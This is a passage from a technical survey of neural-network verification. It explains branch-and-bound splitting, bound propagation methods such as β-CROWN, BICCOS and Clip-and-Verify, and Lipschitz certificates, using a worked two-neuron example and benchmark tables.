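- If x1 lies in [−1, 0], both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 1]. Their upper lines add up to (2·x1 + 4)/3, which is at most 4/3.
- If x1 lies in [0, 1], both lie in [−1, 2]. The lines add up to 4·(x1 + 1)/3, which reaches 8/3, just above 2.6.

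The second box therefore needs another split. Where x2 is also in [0, 1], z1 is never negative and z2 lies in [−1, 1], so

S ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 2.5.

The box with x2 in [−1, 0] gives 2.5 by symmetry. The proof again has three leaves, with bounds of 4/3, 2.5 and 2.5.

Splitting x2 first instead would leave a bound of 8/3 on both halves, and the proof would need four leaves. BaBSB's rule scores a split by its worse half, so it gives the two initial splits the same score.

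ReluVal, introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), also splits inputs. It carries a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs through the network, but at an unstable ReLU it usually replaces them with constants. For the two-neuron example, this gives the interval bound S ≤ 4. Cutting the range of x2 into quarters proves the property, with a bound of 2.5 on each strip. The best input to split therefore also depends on the bounding method. ReluVal chooses which input to split by using gradients to estimate each input's influence on the output. It also samples random points to search for counterexamples.

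The 2018 paper proves that input splitting can make interval bounds as accurate as desired. If every input range is cut into N equal pieces, the excess width of the output interval is at most

2·L·w/N,

where w is the width of the input box and L is a Lipschitz constant for the interval computation. But cutting d inputs into N pieces each produces N^d boxes. Five inputs cut into ten pieces give 100,000 boxes, while cutting each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels just once gives 2^784. Splitting only where the bounds are loose needs fewer boxes, but the growth with dimension remains a problem.

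### Why neuron splitting ends

Each neuron split fixes the state of one unstable ReLU for the rest of the branch. With k unstable neurons, a branch has at most k splits, so the tree has at most 2^k leaves. Once all the neurons on a branch are fixed, the LP is exact, so it proves that part safe, finds a counterexample, or shows that no input produces that combination of states.

Input splitting has no such limit. Suppose the property were S ≤ 2, which holds with a margin of exactly 0. Neuron splitting proves it with three leaves. With input splitting, a square box of side a at the corner x1 = x2 = 1 has an upper bound of 2 + a/2, because z2 still changes sign inside it. Halving a halves the excess over 2 but never removes it. Input splitting is therefore certain to settle a property only if the smallest margin is not exactly 0. ReluVal also limits the number of refinements and reports a timeout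 when it reaches that limit.

The guarantee for neuron splitting requires that the activation has finitely many linear pieces and that the lower bound accounts for the split constraints. Verifiers can also split other activations, as Shmuel and Katz note, but cutting a sigmoid's range into smaller intervals reduces the relaxation's error without eliminating it. The second condition matters in the example when both neurons are on, so that S = 2·x1. The constraints z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 imply x1 ≥ 0, so S can't be negative, but a backward pass that ignores them gives S ≥ −2. No further neuron split could correct this bound, since both neurons are already fixed.

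### Following every path with star sets

Some verifiers compute the exact set of outputs instead of bounding a margin. They describe sets of values as star sets, which Liu and colleagues define as the points

c + r1·a1 + r2·a2 + …,

where the parameters a satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case in which each parameter simply ranges over [−1, 1].

A linear layer changes only c and the vectors r. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the star set in two. It adds z ≥ 0 to the inequalities of one half and z ≤ 0 to those of the other, and sets the neuron's output to 0 in the half where z ≤ 0. Both halves are star sets, so the verifier can represent them exactly.

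In the two-neuron example, the parameters are x1 and x2. Cutting on z1 and z2 gives four stars, on which S equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0. Solving an LP on each star confirms that S never exceeds 2. Branch and bound needed only three leaves because the bound for z1 ≤ 0 was sufficient without splitting on z2. Exact enumeration is therefore branch and bound that prunes only empty stars.

In practice, star-set verifiers try to stop early. According to the tool descriptions in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), NNV samples inputs for counterexamples, then tries approximate star sets, and uses exact ones only if these fail. Similarly, nnenum combines several levels of approximation. Full enumeration is still useful because it lets NNV construct the complete set of counterexamples to a false property, whereas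 branch and bound normally stops at the first.

### Which kind of split to use

An input split can tighten the bounds in every layer. In the two-neuron example, halving the range of x1 narrowed the ranges of both z1 and z2, while splitting on z1 left the range of z2 at [−2, 2]. Input splits also never produce an empty part. But with hundreds of inputs, halving one input's range usually tightens the bounds only slightly, and a neuron split can have a larger effect.

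*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared splitting on inputs with splitting on neurons. On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, simple versions of the two performed similarly, and the best verifier was BaBSB, which splits inputs. On convolutional MNIST networks, which have 784 inputs, BaBSB did badly even on easy properties. BaBSR, which splits the ReLU with the highest estimated benefit, did best overall. Another neuron-splitting version, which solved LPs to recompute every hidden bound, proved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds, so neuron splitting was not enough by itself.

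Input splitting is not always the best choice for networks with few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which neurons in the same layer were highly correlated. On these networks, the input-splitting methods did worst and a MIP solver did best. Fixing one neuron in such a layer can nearly determine several others.

Current tools often support both input and neuron splitting. In the 2025 competition, PyRAT split inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA, a verifier based on zonotopes, split both at once. α,β-CROWN also used a MIP solver for smaller networks.

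### What the scheme leaves out

Basic branch and bound does not record why it could discard a part. Suppose a verifier splits on an irrelevant neuron w before it splits on z1. With w on, it finds that z1 ≤ 0 rules out S ≥ 2.6. It then has to prove this again with w off.

SAT solvers avoid this repetition by conflict learning. When a combination of decisions leads to a contradiction, the solver looks for a smaller combination that is already contradictory and adds a clause forbidding it. Here the clause would require z1 to be positive, which removes the corresponding part of the other half of the search.

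Planet shortens its conflicts with elastic filtering. It gives each fixed neuron a slack variable that allows its constraint to be violated, and solves an LP that minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then sets the largest slack to 0, making that constraint strict again, and repeats until the LP has no solution. The neurons with strict constraints form the conflict.

In Reluplex, a single row of the simplex table can reveal a contradiction. With z1 ≤ 0, the row S = y1 + y2 has y1 = 0 and y2 ≤ 2, but the search requires S ≥ 2.6. No variable in the row can change enough to meet this requirement, so the row proves that this part contains no counterexample. If the contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex can undo all the later splits together. The branch-and-bound description represents this only as a lower bound above 0, omitting the reason for the contradiction and the pivots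 that led to it.

Several later verifiers build on conflict learning. NeuralSAT combines it with approximate bounds on the network's values. DeepCDCL learns and manages clauses asynchronously to reduce overhead, as *MUC-G4* (2025) describes.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts from one verification problem in the next. It proves that a conflict remains valid for the same network if the new input set lies inside the old one and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. For example, S can't reach 2.6 when z1 ≤ 0, so under the same condition it can't reach 2.6 on a smaller square inside the original, or 2.8 on the original square. It might still reach 2.6 on a larger square, or 1.9 on the original one.

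Elsaleh and colleagues added this method to Marabou, using a SAT solver to check each subproblem against the inherited conflicts. They tested it on searches for the largest robust radius, on repeated input splitting and on finding minimal sets of input features that determine a prediction. The method made verification up to 1.9 times faster. In a search for the largest robust radius, a query can reuse conflicts from queries at larger radii but not from those at smaller ones.

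## How do current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch and bound?

Branch and bound needs a new bound for every subproblem, and a hard property can produce millions of subproblems. Many early exact verifiers solved a linear program for each subproblem. α,β-CROWN and similar tools run a backward pass instead, because a GPU can run thousands of these passes at once. But a plain backward pass makes poor use of split constraints, so it had to be extended before it could replace the linear program.

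### What a plain backward pass ignores

After a split, the backward pass replaces the neuron's two lines with one, but it still optimises the final linear function over the whole input set, including inputs that violate the split constraint. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the pass bounds each neuron independently, so a constraint on one neuron can't affect the others.

In the two-neuron example, suppose we want an upper bound on ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) on the branch where z2 ≥ 0. The second neuron outputs z2, and the first neuron's upper line is z1/2 + 1, so

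ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) ≤ z1/2 + 1 − z2 = 1 − x1/2 + 3·x2/2.

The right side reaches 3 over the input square, at x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. But z2 is −2 there, so this input is outside the branch. The true maximum on the branch is 2, at x1 = x2 = 1.

The split has made the bound worse, although splits are meant to tighten bounds. Before the split, the second neuron had the lower line α·z2, and any slope α up to 1/2 gave a bound of 2. The split forces the slope to 1. A verifier can keep using the earlier bound, which still holds on the branch.

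*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out a further problem. Some combinations of splits rule out every input, and a pass that ignores the split constraints often fails to detect this. The search is then incomplete unless the verifier runs a separate, slower check.

### One multiplier per split

β-CROWN handles a split constraint by Lagrangian duality. On the branch where z2 ≥ 0, the product β·z2 is never negative if β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. In the example, the bound becomes

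1 − x1/2 + 3·x2/2 + β·(x1 − x2) = 1 + (β − 1/2)·x1 + (3/2 − β)·x2,

and its maximum over the square is

1 + |β − 1/2| + |3/2 − β|.

This bound is 3 at β = 0 and equals the exact value of 2 for any β between 0.5 and 1.5. It rises again above 1.5.

Each split has its own multiplier β. For a lower bound, the backward pass subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the split is z ≥ 0, and adds β if the split is z ≤ 0. The extra work is one addition per split neuron, plus the gradient steps that tune β together with the slopes α. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the tuning can stop at any time.

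The multipliers also tighten the bound when both neurons are on. In that case S = 2·x1, and the plain pass gives only S ≥ −2. Setting both multipliers to 1 gives a lower bound of 2·x1 − z1 − z2 = 0, which is exact.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect empty branches. Suppose earlier splits have restricted x1 to [−1, −0.5]. Either neuron can still be on, but not both, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative. On the branch that requires both to be on, setting both multipliers to β gives S ≤ 2·(1 + β)·x1 ≤ −(1 + β). This bound falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can discard the branch whatever threshold it is checking.

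When l and u are fixed, β-CROWN's bound with the best α and β equals the optimum of the triangle LP with the split constraints included. A few gradient steps may not reach this value. Wang and colleagues also show that β-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that LP if it tunes the bounds of the hidden layers too. Verifiers rarely do this during the search, because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing implementations compute l and u once at the start and then tune only the final bound.

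On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues found that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with LPs. If time runs out before the search finishes, the lowest bound among the remaining parts is still a valid bound for the whole problem. When stopped early, β-CROWN with branch and bound proved more images robust than a semidefinite verifier did, in about a thousandth of the time.

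### Adding cutting planes

GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, extends the backward pass to arbitrary cutting planes. A cut can involve neurons from any layers, through their inputs z, their outputs y and the on/off variables δ of the mixed-integer encoding. Each cut gets a non-negative multiplier, so the verifier can use it without an LP solver.

For the two-neuron example, the useful cut is the joint inequality y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1. With multiplier μ, the bound on S is

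y1 + y2 + μ·((z1 + z2)/2 + 1 − y1 − y2).

For μ between 0 and 1, replacing the neurons with their upper lines turns this into x1 + 2 − μ, which is at most 3 − μ. Any μ above 0.4 therefore proves that S stays below 2.6 without splitting, and μ = 1 gives the exact maximum of 2.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer solver that it runs on the same verification problem. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) notes that this works well on small networks, but that on large ones the solver may reach the time limit without returning any cuts.

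### Cuts from finished branches

Zhou, Brix and colleagues instead take cuts from the search itself, in a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property on a branch where the neurons in a set P are on and those in a set N are off. A counterexample can't have this combination of states, so it must satisfy

Σ_{i in P} δ_i − Σ_{i in N} δ_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. If the branch had neurons 1 and 3 off, for example, the cut is δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

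Unlike ordinary cutting planes, BICCOS cuts can exclude real inputs, but only inputs that the verifier has already proved safe. The idea resembles conflict learning in SAT solvers, but the verifier adds each cut to the linear relaxation, so the cut can tighten a subproblem before the verifier has split on any of the neurons involved.

Cuts with fewer variables exclude more of the search space, so BICCOS scores how much each split contributed to the proof and tries to drop the less important ones. If the property can still be proved without them, the cut can leave out their variables.

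BICCOS also grows several shallow search trees before the main search, to collect cuts from different starting splits. In the two-neuron example, one tree can split on z1 and prove the case z1 ≤ 0, which gives the cut δ1 ≥ 1. Another can split on z2 and prove the case z2 ≤ 0, which gives δ2 ≥ 1. Together the cuts force both neurons on, so S = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which completes the proof without either tree splitting on both neurons.

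All subproblems share one list of cuts. The original GCP-CROWN formula did not handle cuts containing δ variables that a later split had fixed, and rewriting the cuts for each subproblem would be slow. Zhou, Brix and colleagues changed the formula so that the multipliers for the splits account for the fixed variables and the cuts can stay unchanged.

### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the two-neuron example, the backward pass gives a margin of at least 0.6 − x1. This fails to prove the property on the whole square, but it does prove it wherever x1 < 0.6. The verifier can therefore clip the range of x1 to [0.6, 1]. Both neurons' inputs then lie in [−0.4, 2], and their upper lines add up to

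5·x1/3 + 2/3 ≤ 7/3 ≈ 2.33.

This proves the property without any splits.

The method has two versions. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box, as in this example. To find the new limit for one input, it sets the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves the constraint for that input. The number of operations is proportional to the number of inputs. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear bounds of the hidden neurons over the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this update took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while rerunning the backward passes could take 10 seconds.

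A neuron split can also supply the constraint. If the split requires z ≥ 0, the stored upper bound on z must also be at least 0. That bound is linear in the input, so it gives a linear constraint even in a deep layer, where z ≥ 0 itself is not a linear condition on the input.

However, a box can't represent every constraint. The split z1 ≤ 0 means x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which cuts the input square in half along a diagonal. The smallest box around either half is the whole square, so relaxed clipping can't shrink it.

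*Complete clipping* keeps the constraint and uses it to bound each hidden neuron directly. Suppose another neuron has the input 2·x1 + x2, which reaches 3 over the whole square. With a multiplier β for x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the upper bound becomes

|2 − β| + |1 − β|,

which is 1 for any β between 1 and 2. A function of this kind bends only where one of its coefficients passes through 0. The verifier sorts these points and finds the exact optimum in about n·log n steps for n inputs. With several constraints, it tunes one multiplier at a time and may stop short of the optimum. Because it has to repeat this work for each neuron in each subproblem, it usually selects only the neurons that seem most important.

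The table gives Zhou, Chavez and colleagues' results for ℓ∞ perturbations. Each cell shows the share of properties proved, the average time and the average number of subproblems. The averages cover only the properties that each method proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%; 5.3 s; 12,621 | 48.5%; 4.8 s; 8,186 | 48.5%; 3.9 s; 3,623 | 45.5%; 1.4 s; 1,037 | 48.5%; 3.1 s; 2,074 |
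| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47%; 8.3 s; 7,256 | 49.5%; 12.2 s; 9,846 | 51%; 10.8 s; 5,758 | 49%; 7.5 s; 4,951 | 51.5%; 7.7 s; 2,678 |
| oval22 | 66.7%; 29.4 s; 30,950 | 83.3%; 63.5 s; 16,615 | 83.3%; 31.7 s; 12,730 | 73.3%; 28.2 s; 20,191 | 90%; 46.5 s; 14,033 |
| cifar100 | 59.5%; 8.2 s; 1,536 | Not run | 60.5%; 8.8 s; 770 | 63%; 6.6 s; 153 | 65.5%; 8.2 s; 122 |
| tinyimagenet | 67.5%; 8.7 s; 831 | Not run | 69%; 9.7 s; 498 | 70%; 9.5 s; 188 | 72%; 10.5 s; 118 |

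Cuts made the largest difference on oval22, where GCP-CROWN and BICCOS both raised the share proved from 66.7% to 83.3%, and BICCOS took half as long as GCP-CROWN on average. On the two largest benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet, clipping helped β-CROWN more than BICCOS did. Combining the techniques proved the largest share, or tied for it, on every benchmark.

A method's average time can rise because it proves harder properties. The fairest comparison of time is on CNN-A-Adv, where β-CROWN proved the same share of properties, 45.5%, with and without clipping. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems there by a factor of 12 and the time by a factor of 4.

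### Activations other than ReLU

GenBaB, a 2025 method by Shi and colleagues, extends neuron splitting from ReLU to other nonlinear functions. A split can use any point s, giving the cases z ≤ s and z ≥ s. For ReLU, s = 0 is the natural choice because the function is linear on each side of it. A smooth nonlinear function has no such point, so the verifier has to choose s.

Each split still reduces the relaxation's error. Suppose a network computes z² for z in [−2, 2]. The tightest pair of parallel lines around the curve has a vertical gap of 4. If the verifier splits at 0, the tightest pair on each half has a gap of 1. The gap for z² is a quarter of the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval divides the gap by 4. The gap never reaches 0, so the verifier may have to split the same neuron many times.

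The split constraints remain linear in z, so the multipliers and clipping described above also work here. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested clipping on a small vision transformer with softmax layers and about 76,000 parameters. Adding clipping to branch and bound raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61%, and reduced the average time from 22 to 11 seconds and the average number of subproblems from 150 to 85.

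### Choosing what to split

Trying every possible split would take too long, so verifiers estimate the benefit of each one. BaBSR, a widely used rule, bases its estimate on the bound the verifier has just computed. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that the dual bound is a sum with a term for each neuron, so finding a neuron's contribution to the error takes almost no extra computation.

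The main part of the BaBSR score, which Clip-and-Verify also uses to select neurons, is the size of the neuron's coefficient times the height of its upper line at z = 0,

−u·l/(u − l).

It counts only neurons whose coefficient makes the bound use the upper line. In the two-neuron example, both neurons have a height of 1 and a coefficient of −1, so their scores are equal.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, instead measure the error at the input that minimises the linear lower bound on the margin. If the real margin there is negative, the verifier has found a counterexample. Otherwise, their rule, DRG, scores each neuron by the size of its coefficient times the gap between its upper line and the ReLU at that input.

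The two rules can rank neurons differently. Suppose neuron A has bounds [−10, 10] and receives 9 at the chosen input, while neuron B has bounds [−4, 4] and receives 0. If their coefficients are equal, BaBSR ranks A higher because A's height is 5 and B's is 2. DRG ranks B higher because, at this input, B's upper line is 2 above the ReLU and A's is 0.5 above it.

DRG ignores errors from the lower lines because α-CROWN can already reduce them by tuning the slopes. When Li and colleagues included these errors, the search needed far more branches. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of branches rose from 578 to 43,855 on problems both versions solved.

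FSB, the standard rule in α,β-CROWN, takes longer to make each decision. It shortlists neurons using BaBSR, tries splitting each one, and keeps the split that improves the bounds most. The table compares the three rules' average number of branches and average time on CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699; 9.8 s | 8; 7.1 s | 6; 10.3 s |
| Wide | 33,533; 25.2 s | 52,884; 30.9 s | 19,768; 19.6 s |
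| Base | 63,474; 40.7 s | 48,757; 29.4 s | 34,936; 26.1 s |

FSB needed the fewest branches on all three networks, but DRG was faster on the deep network because it spent less time choosing where to branch. On the wide network, DRG was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems but did worse on average, because its searches became very large on a few problems.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead. Their score favours splits that help both halves. If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, one version of the score is

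a·b/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five neurons in each half scores about 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8.

Davis and colleagues use lookahead only for the first few rounds, because a bad split near the top of the tree affects everything below it. In α,β-CROWN, they tested 15 candidates in each of the first five rounds and then returned to FSB. On problems that needed branch and bound, this gave average speedups of 15% to 24%, depending on the benchmark, and solved two more problems in total. In Marabou, lookahead reduced the time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds but increased it for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

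Lookahead also produces new bounds on hidden neurons, since a bound that holds on both halves of a split holds for the whole problem. Davis and colleagues use these bounds in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. They consider the step unsound there because tightening l and u can loosen CROWN's other bounds. That seems too cautious, because a bound that the verifier has proved on both halves is still valid, even though the loosening could make some of the new bounds useless.

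The verifier also has to choose which subproblem to work on next. The method in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes subproblems that are deep in the tree and have very negative bounds, because these seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It sometimes visits less promising parts of the tree to avoid missing counterexamples there. The method was up to 15 times faster than the baselines on MNIST and up to 25 times faster on CIFAR-10.

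### When fewer subproblems save time

Total time depends on the number of subproblems and the time spent on each. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues measured this trade-off on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs: lsnc (neural controllers), acasxu (the ACAS Xu networks) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved. In the third column, the verifier clips after each split, so it clips each half of the box separately.

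| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed, after the split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million; 115 s | 92.4 million; 99 s | 66.4 million; 98 s | 5.3 million; 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million; 281 s | 3.1 million; 151 s | 2.6 million; 150 s | 1.5 million; 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million; 1,581 s | 2.7 million; 1,194 s | 2.3 million; 1,166 s | 2.1 million; 2,846 s |

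On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but reduced the total time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the total time, because each one took almost four times as long. Relaxed clipping removed fewer subproblems than complete clipping on all three benchmarks but was faster on two of them.

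Complete clipping helped most on very long searches. For one drone controller, the verifier reached the three-day time limit without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, after 2.6 billion subproblems, and in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion. On a harder version of the task, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

GPUs make bounds that take little compute more useful because they can process many subproblems together. A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run in large batches. LP solvers usually run on a CPU, and Li and colleagues note that moving between the CPU and GPU slows down a search that handles thousands of subproblems in parallel.

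Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared complete clipping with the LP solver Gurobi on one ACAS Xu problem. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, with an average error of 0.00085 in the bounds. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds when limited to ten iterations, with an average error of 0.0007. A single iteration took 2.08 seconds, so most of the time went into preparing the problem. PDLP, a Google solver for very large LPs, returned no valid bound in 38% of cases even after 20 iterations.

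But fast bounds don't help if they are too loose. In Xu and colleagues' tests, parallel backward passes beat LPs only after the slopes used in the passes were tuned. β-CROWN and clipping similarly do some extra computation on each subproblem to avoid a much larger search.

The best number of neurons to clip depends on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network called CNN-A-Mix, β-CROWN without clipping visited 6,109 subproblems on average and took 4.2 seconds. Applying complete clipping to 20 neurons per layer reduced the number of subproblems to 4,462 with almost no change in time, and the verifier proved two more properties. Clipping every neuron reduced the number to 1,882 but increased the time to 8.2 seconds. On lsnc, each increase in the share of neurons clipped made the search faster, and clipping all of them reduced the total time from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds.

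## How do Lipschitz bounds and probabilistic certificates relate to these methods?

The verifiers described so far bound the values a network can take over one ball. A Lipschitz certificate instead limits how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f, in a given norm, is the smallest K for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

If the margin m has Lipschitz constant K, then its value anywhere in a ball of radius ε around x0 is at least m(x0) − K·ε, so the network is robust in that ball whenever m(x0) > K·ε. An upper bound on K can be used in place of K. If that bound holds for all inputs, a verifier computes it only once, and certifying each image then takes one forward pass. The certified radius is m(x0)/K.

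In the two-neuron example, S is 0 at the centre and the radius is 1, so S never exceeds K. Any upper bound on K below 2.6 proves the property.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The simplest bound on K is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and ReLU never stretches a change. For changes measured in ℓ∞, the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Both layers in the example have norm 2, so the product is 4 and S ≤ 4. IBP gives the same bound because it also doesn't account for the cancellation of x2.

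For ℓ2 changes, each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2. This gives the exact bound when the inputs fill the disc of radius 1. But the corners of the square are √2 from the centre, so on the square this constant gives only S ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes this conversion as a simple alternative to its own method, which gives a tighter bound here.

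### Bounding the gradient

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves that the Lipschitz constant over an open region equals the largest norm of the gradient there. For ℓ∞ changes to the input, the norm used is the dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Where a ReLU bends and no gradient exists, the theorem uses averages of nearby gradients.

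In the two-neuron example, the gradient of S is (2, 0) where both neurons are on, (1, 1) or (1, −1) where only one is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. The largest norm is 2, so the exact Lipschitz constant gives S ≤ 2, which is also the true maximum.

This works so well because S grows in proportion to distance along any ray from the origin. In general, the certificate is computed as if the steepest slope in the ball continued from the centre to the edge. Suppose we move the centre to (−1, 0) and keep the radius at 1. S is still 0 at the centre and the largest gradient norm is still 2, so the certificate again gives S ≤ 2. Both neurons' inputs now lie in [−3, 1], and linear bounds give S ≤ (x1 + 3)/2 ≤ 1.5. The true maximum is 1. Even an exact Lipschitz constant can therefore give a looser bound than a backward pass.

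*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the gradient over a ball by applying linear bound propagation to the gradient calculation. That calculation multiplies the gradient J reaching a neuron by the ReLU's slope, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For an unstable neuron, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). These limits equal −ReLU(−J) and ReLU(J), so the usual linear bounds for a ReLU apply to them too. An earlier method, RecurJac, is the special case that uses intervals when J can have either sign.

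If the two neurons in the example have slopes s1 and s2, the gradient is (s1 + s2, s1 − s2). The first entry is at most 2 and the second lies in [−1, 1], so this method gives K ≤ 3. Splitting on z1 gives the exact bound, which is 2. With s1 = 1, the norm is (1 + s2) + (1 − s2) = 2, and with s1 = 0 it is 2·s2, which is at most 2.

The table shows the average ℓ∞ constants that Shi and colleagues computed around 100 test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs.

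| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | With neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3-layer fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | Not run |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | Not run |

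The improvement over the product is greatest in the deeper networks, but the constants are still large. Even with a constant of 397, a score could change by up to about 0.4 when every pixel changes by 0.001.

Gradient bounds can prove properties other than robustness. For a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, Shi and colleagues proved for 98% of the test cases that the predicted confidence rises with weekly working hours when the other features stay fixed.

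### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

With one hidden layer, each neuron that is on adds a fixed vector to the gradient. The Lipschitz constant is the gradient's greatest length over all sets of neurons that can be on together. With n neurons, there are up to 2^n such sets.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for one hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend this from the ℓ2 norm to every ℓp norm. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis had stated a stronger limit on approximation, but their theorem no longer establishes it because it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

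LipMIP, an exact method, extends the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network. The on/off variable δ that describes a neuron in the forward pass also multiplies the gradient passing back through it. LipMIP can stop early with a valid upper bound, but that bound may be loose. On the fully connected MNIST network in the table, the bound averaged 14,219 after two minutes, more than four times the product of norms.

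### Semidefinite estimates

Raghunathan and colleagues make the problem easier by letting each neuron's slope take any value in [0, 1], whether or not an input can produce that combination of slopes. They then relax the products of variables to a positive semidefinite matrix, as in the SDP verifiers. For the two-neuron example this gives K ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which proves the property. The basic SDP over neuron values gives the same bound on S.

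Their SDP depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of classes serves every image. They also trained with the bound, and the resulting MNIST network had a test error of 4.2%. The certificate guaranteed that no ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 could raise that error above 35%. Their later SDP bounds the margin over each ball directly, so every image requires solving a new problem.

For ℓ2 changes, the best-known SDP is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. When a ReLU's input changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δy between 0 and Δz, so Δy·(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest K for which some multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 satisfy

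K²·‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ λ_i·Δy_i·(Δz_i − Δy_i) ≥ 0

for every choice of Δx and Δy. The sum is never negative for a real network, so ‖Δf‖ is at most K·‖Δx‖. In the two-neuron example, λ = 4 for both neurons gives K = 2, the exact ℓ2 constant.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) shows that, for one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of a natural SDP relaxation of the largest gradient norm, and that the ℓ∞ version of this relaxation is essentially the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. The ℓ2 estimate is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the constant computed by treating every on/off pattern as possible, and the ℓ∞ estimate is less than 1.79 times the corresponding constant. These constants can themselves exceed the true Lipschitz constants.

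The most accurate version of LipSDP also had constraints linking pairs of neurons, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this version is unsound. The constraints assumed that the difference between two neurons' outputs changes in the same direction as the difference between their inputs. This fails, for example, when one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1. On a small tanh network with a true Lipschitz constant of about 1, the version with these constraints accepted constants arbitrarily close to 0. The version shown above, which has a separate multiplier for each neuron, is sound.

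*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this kind as much less scalable than products of norms.

### Randomized smoothing

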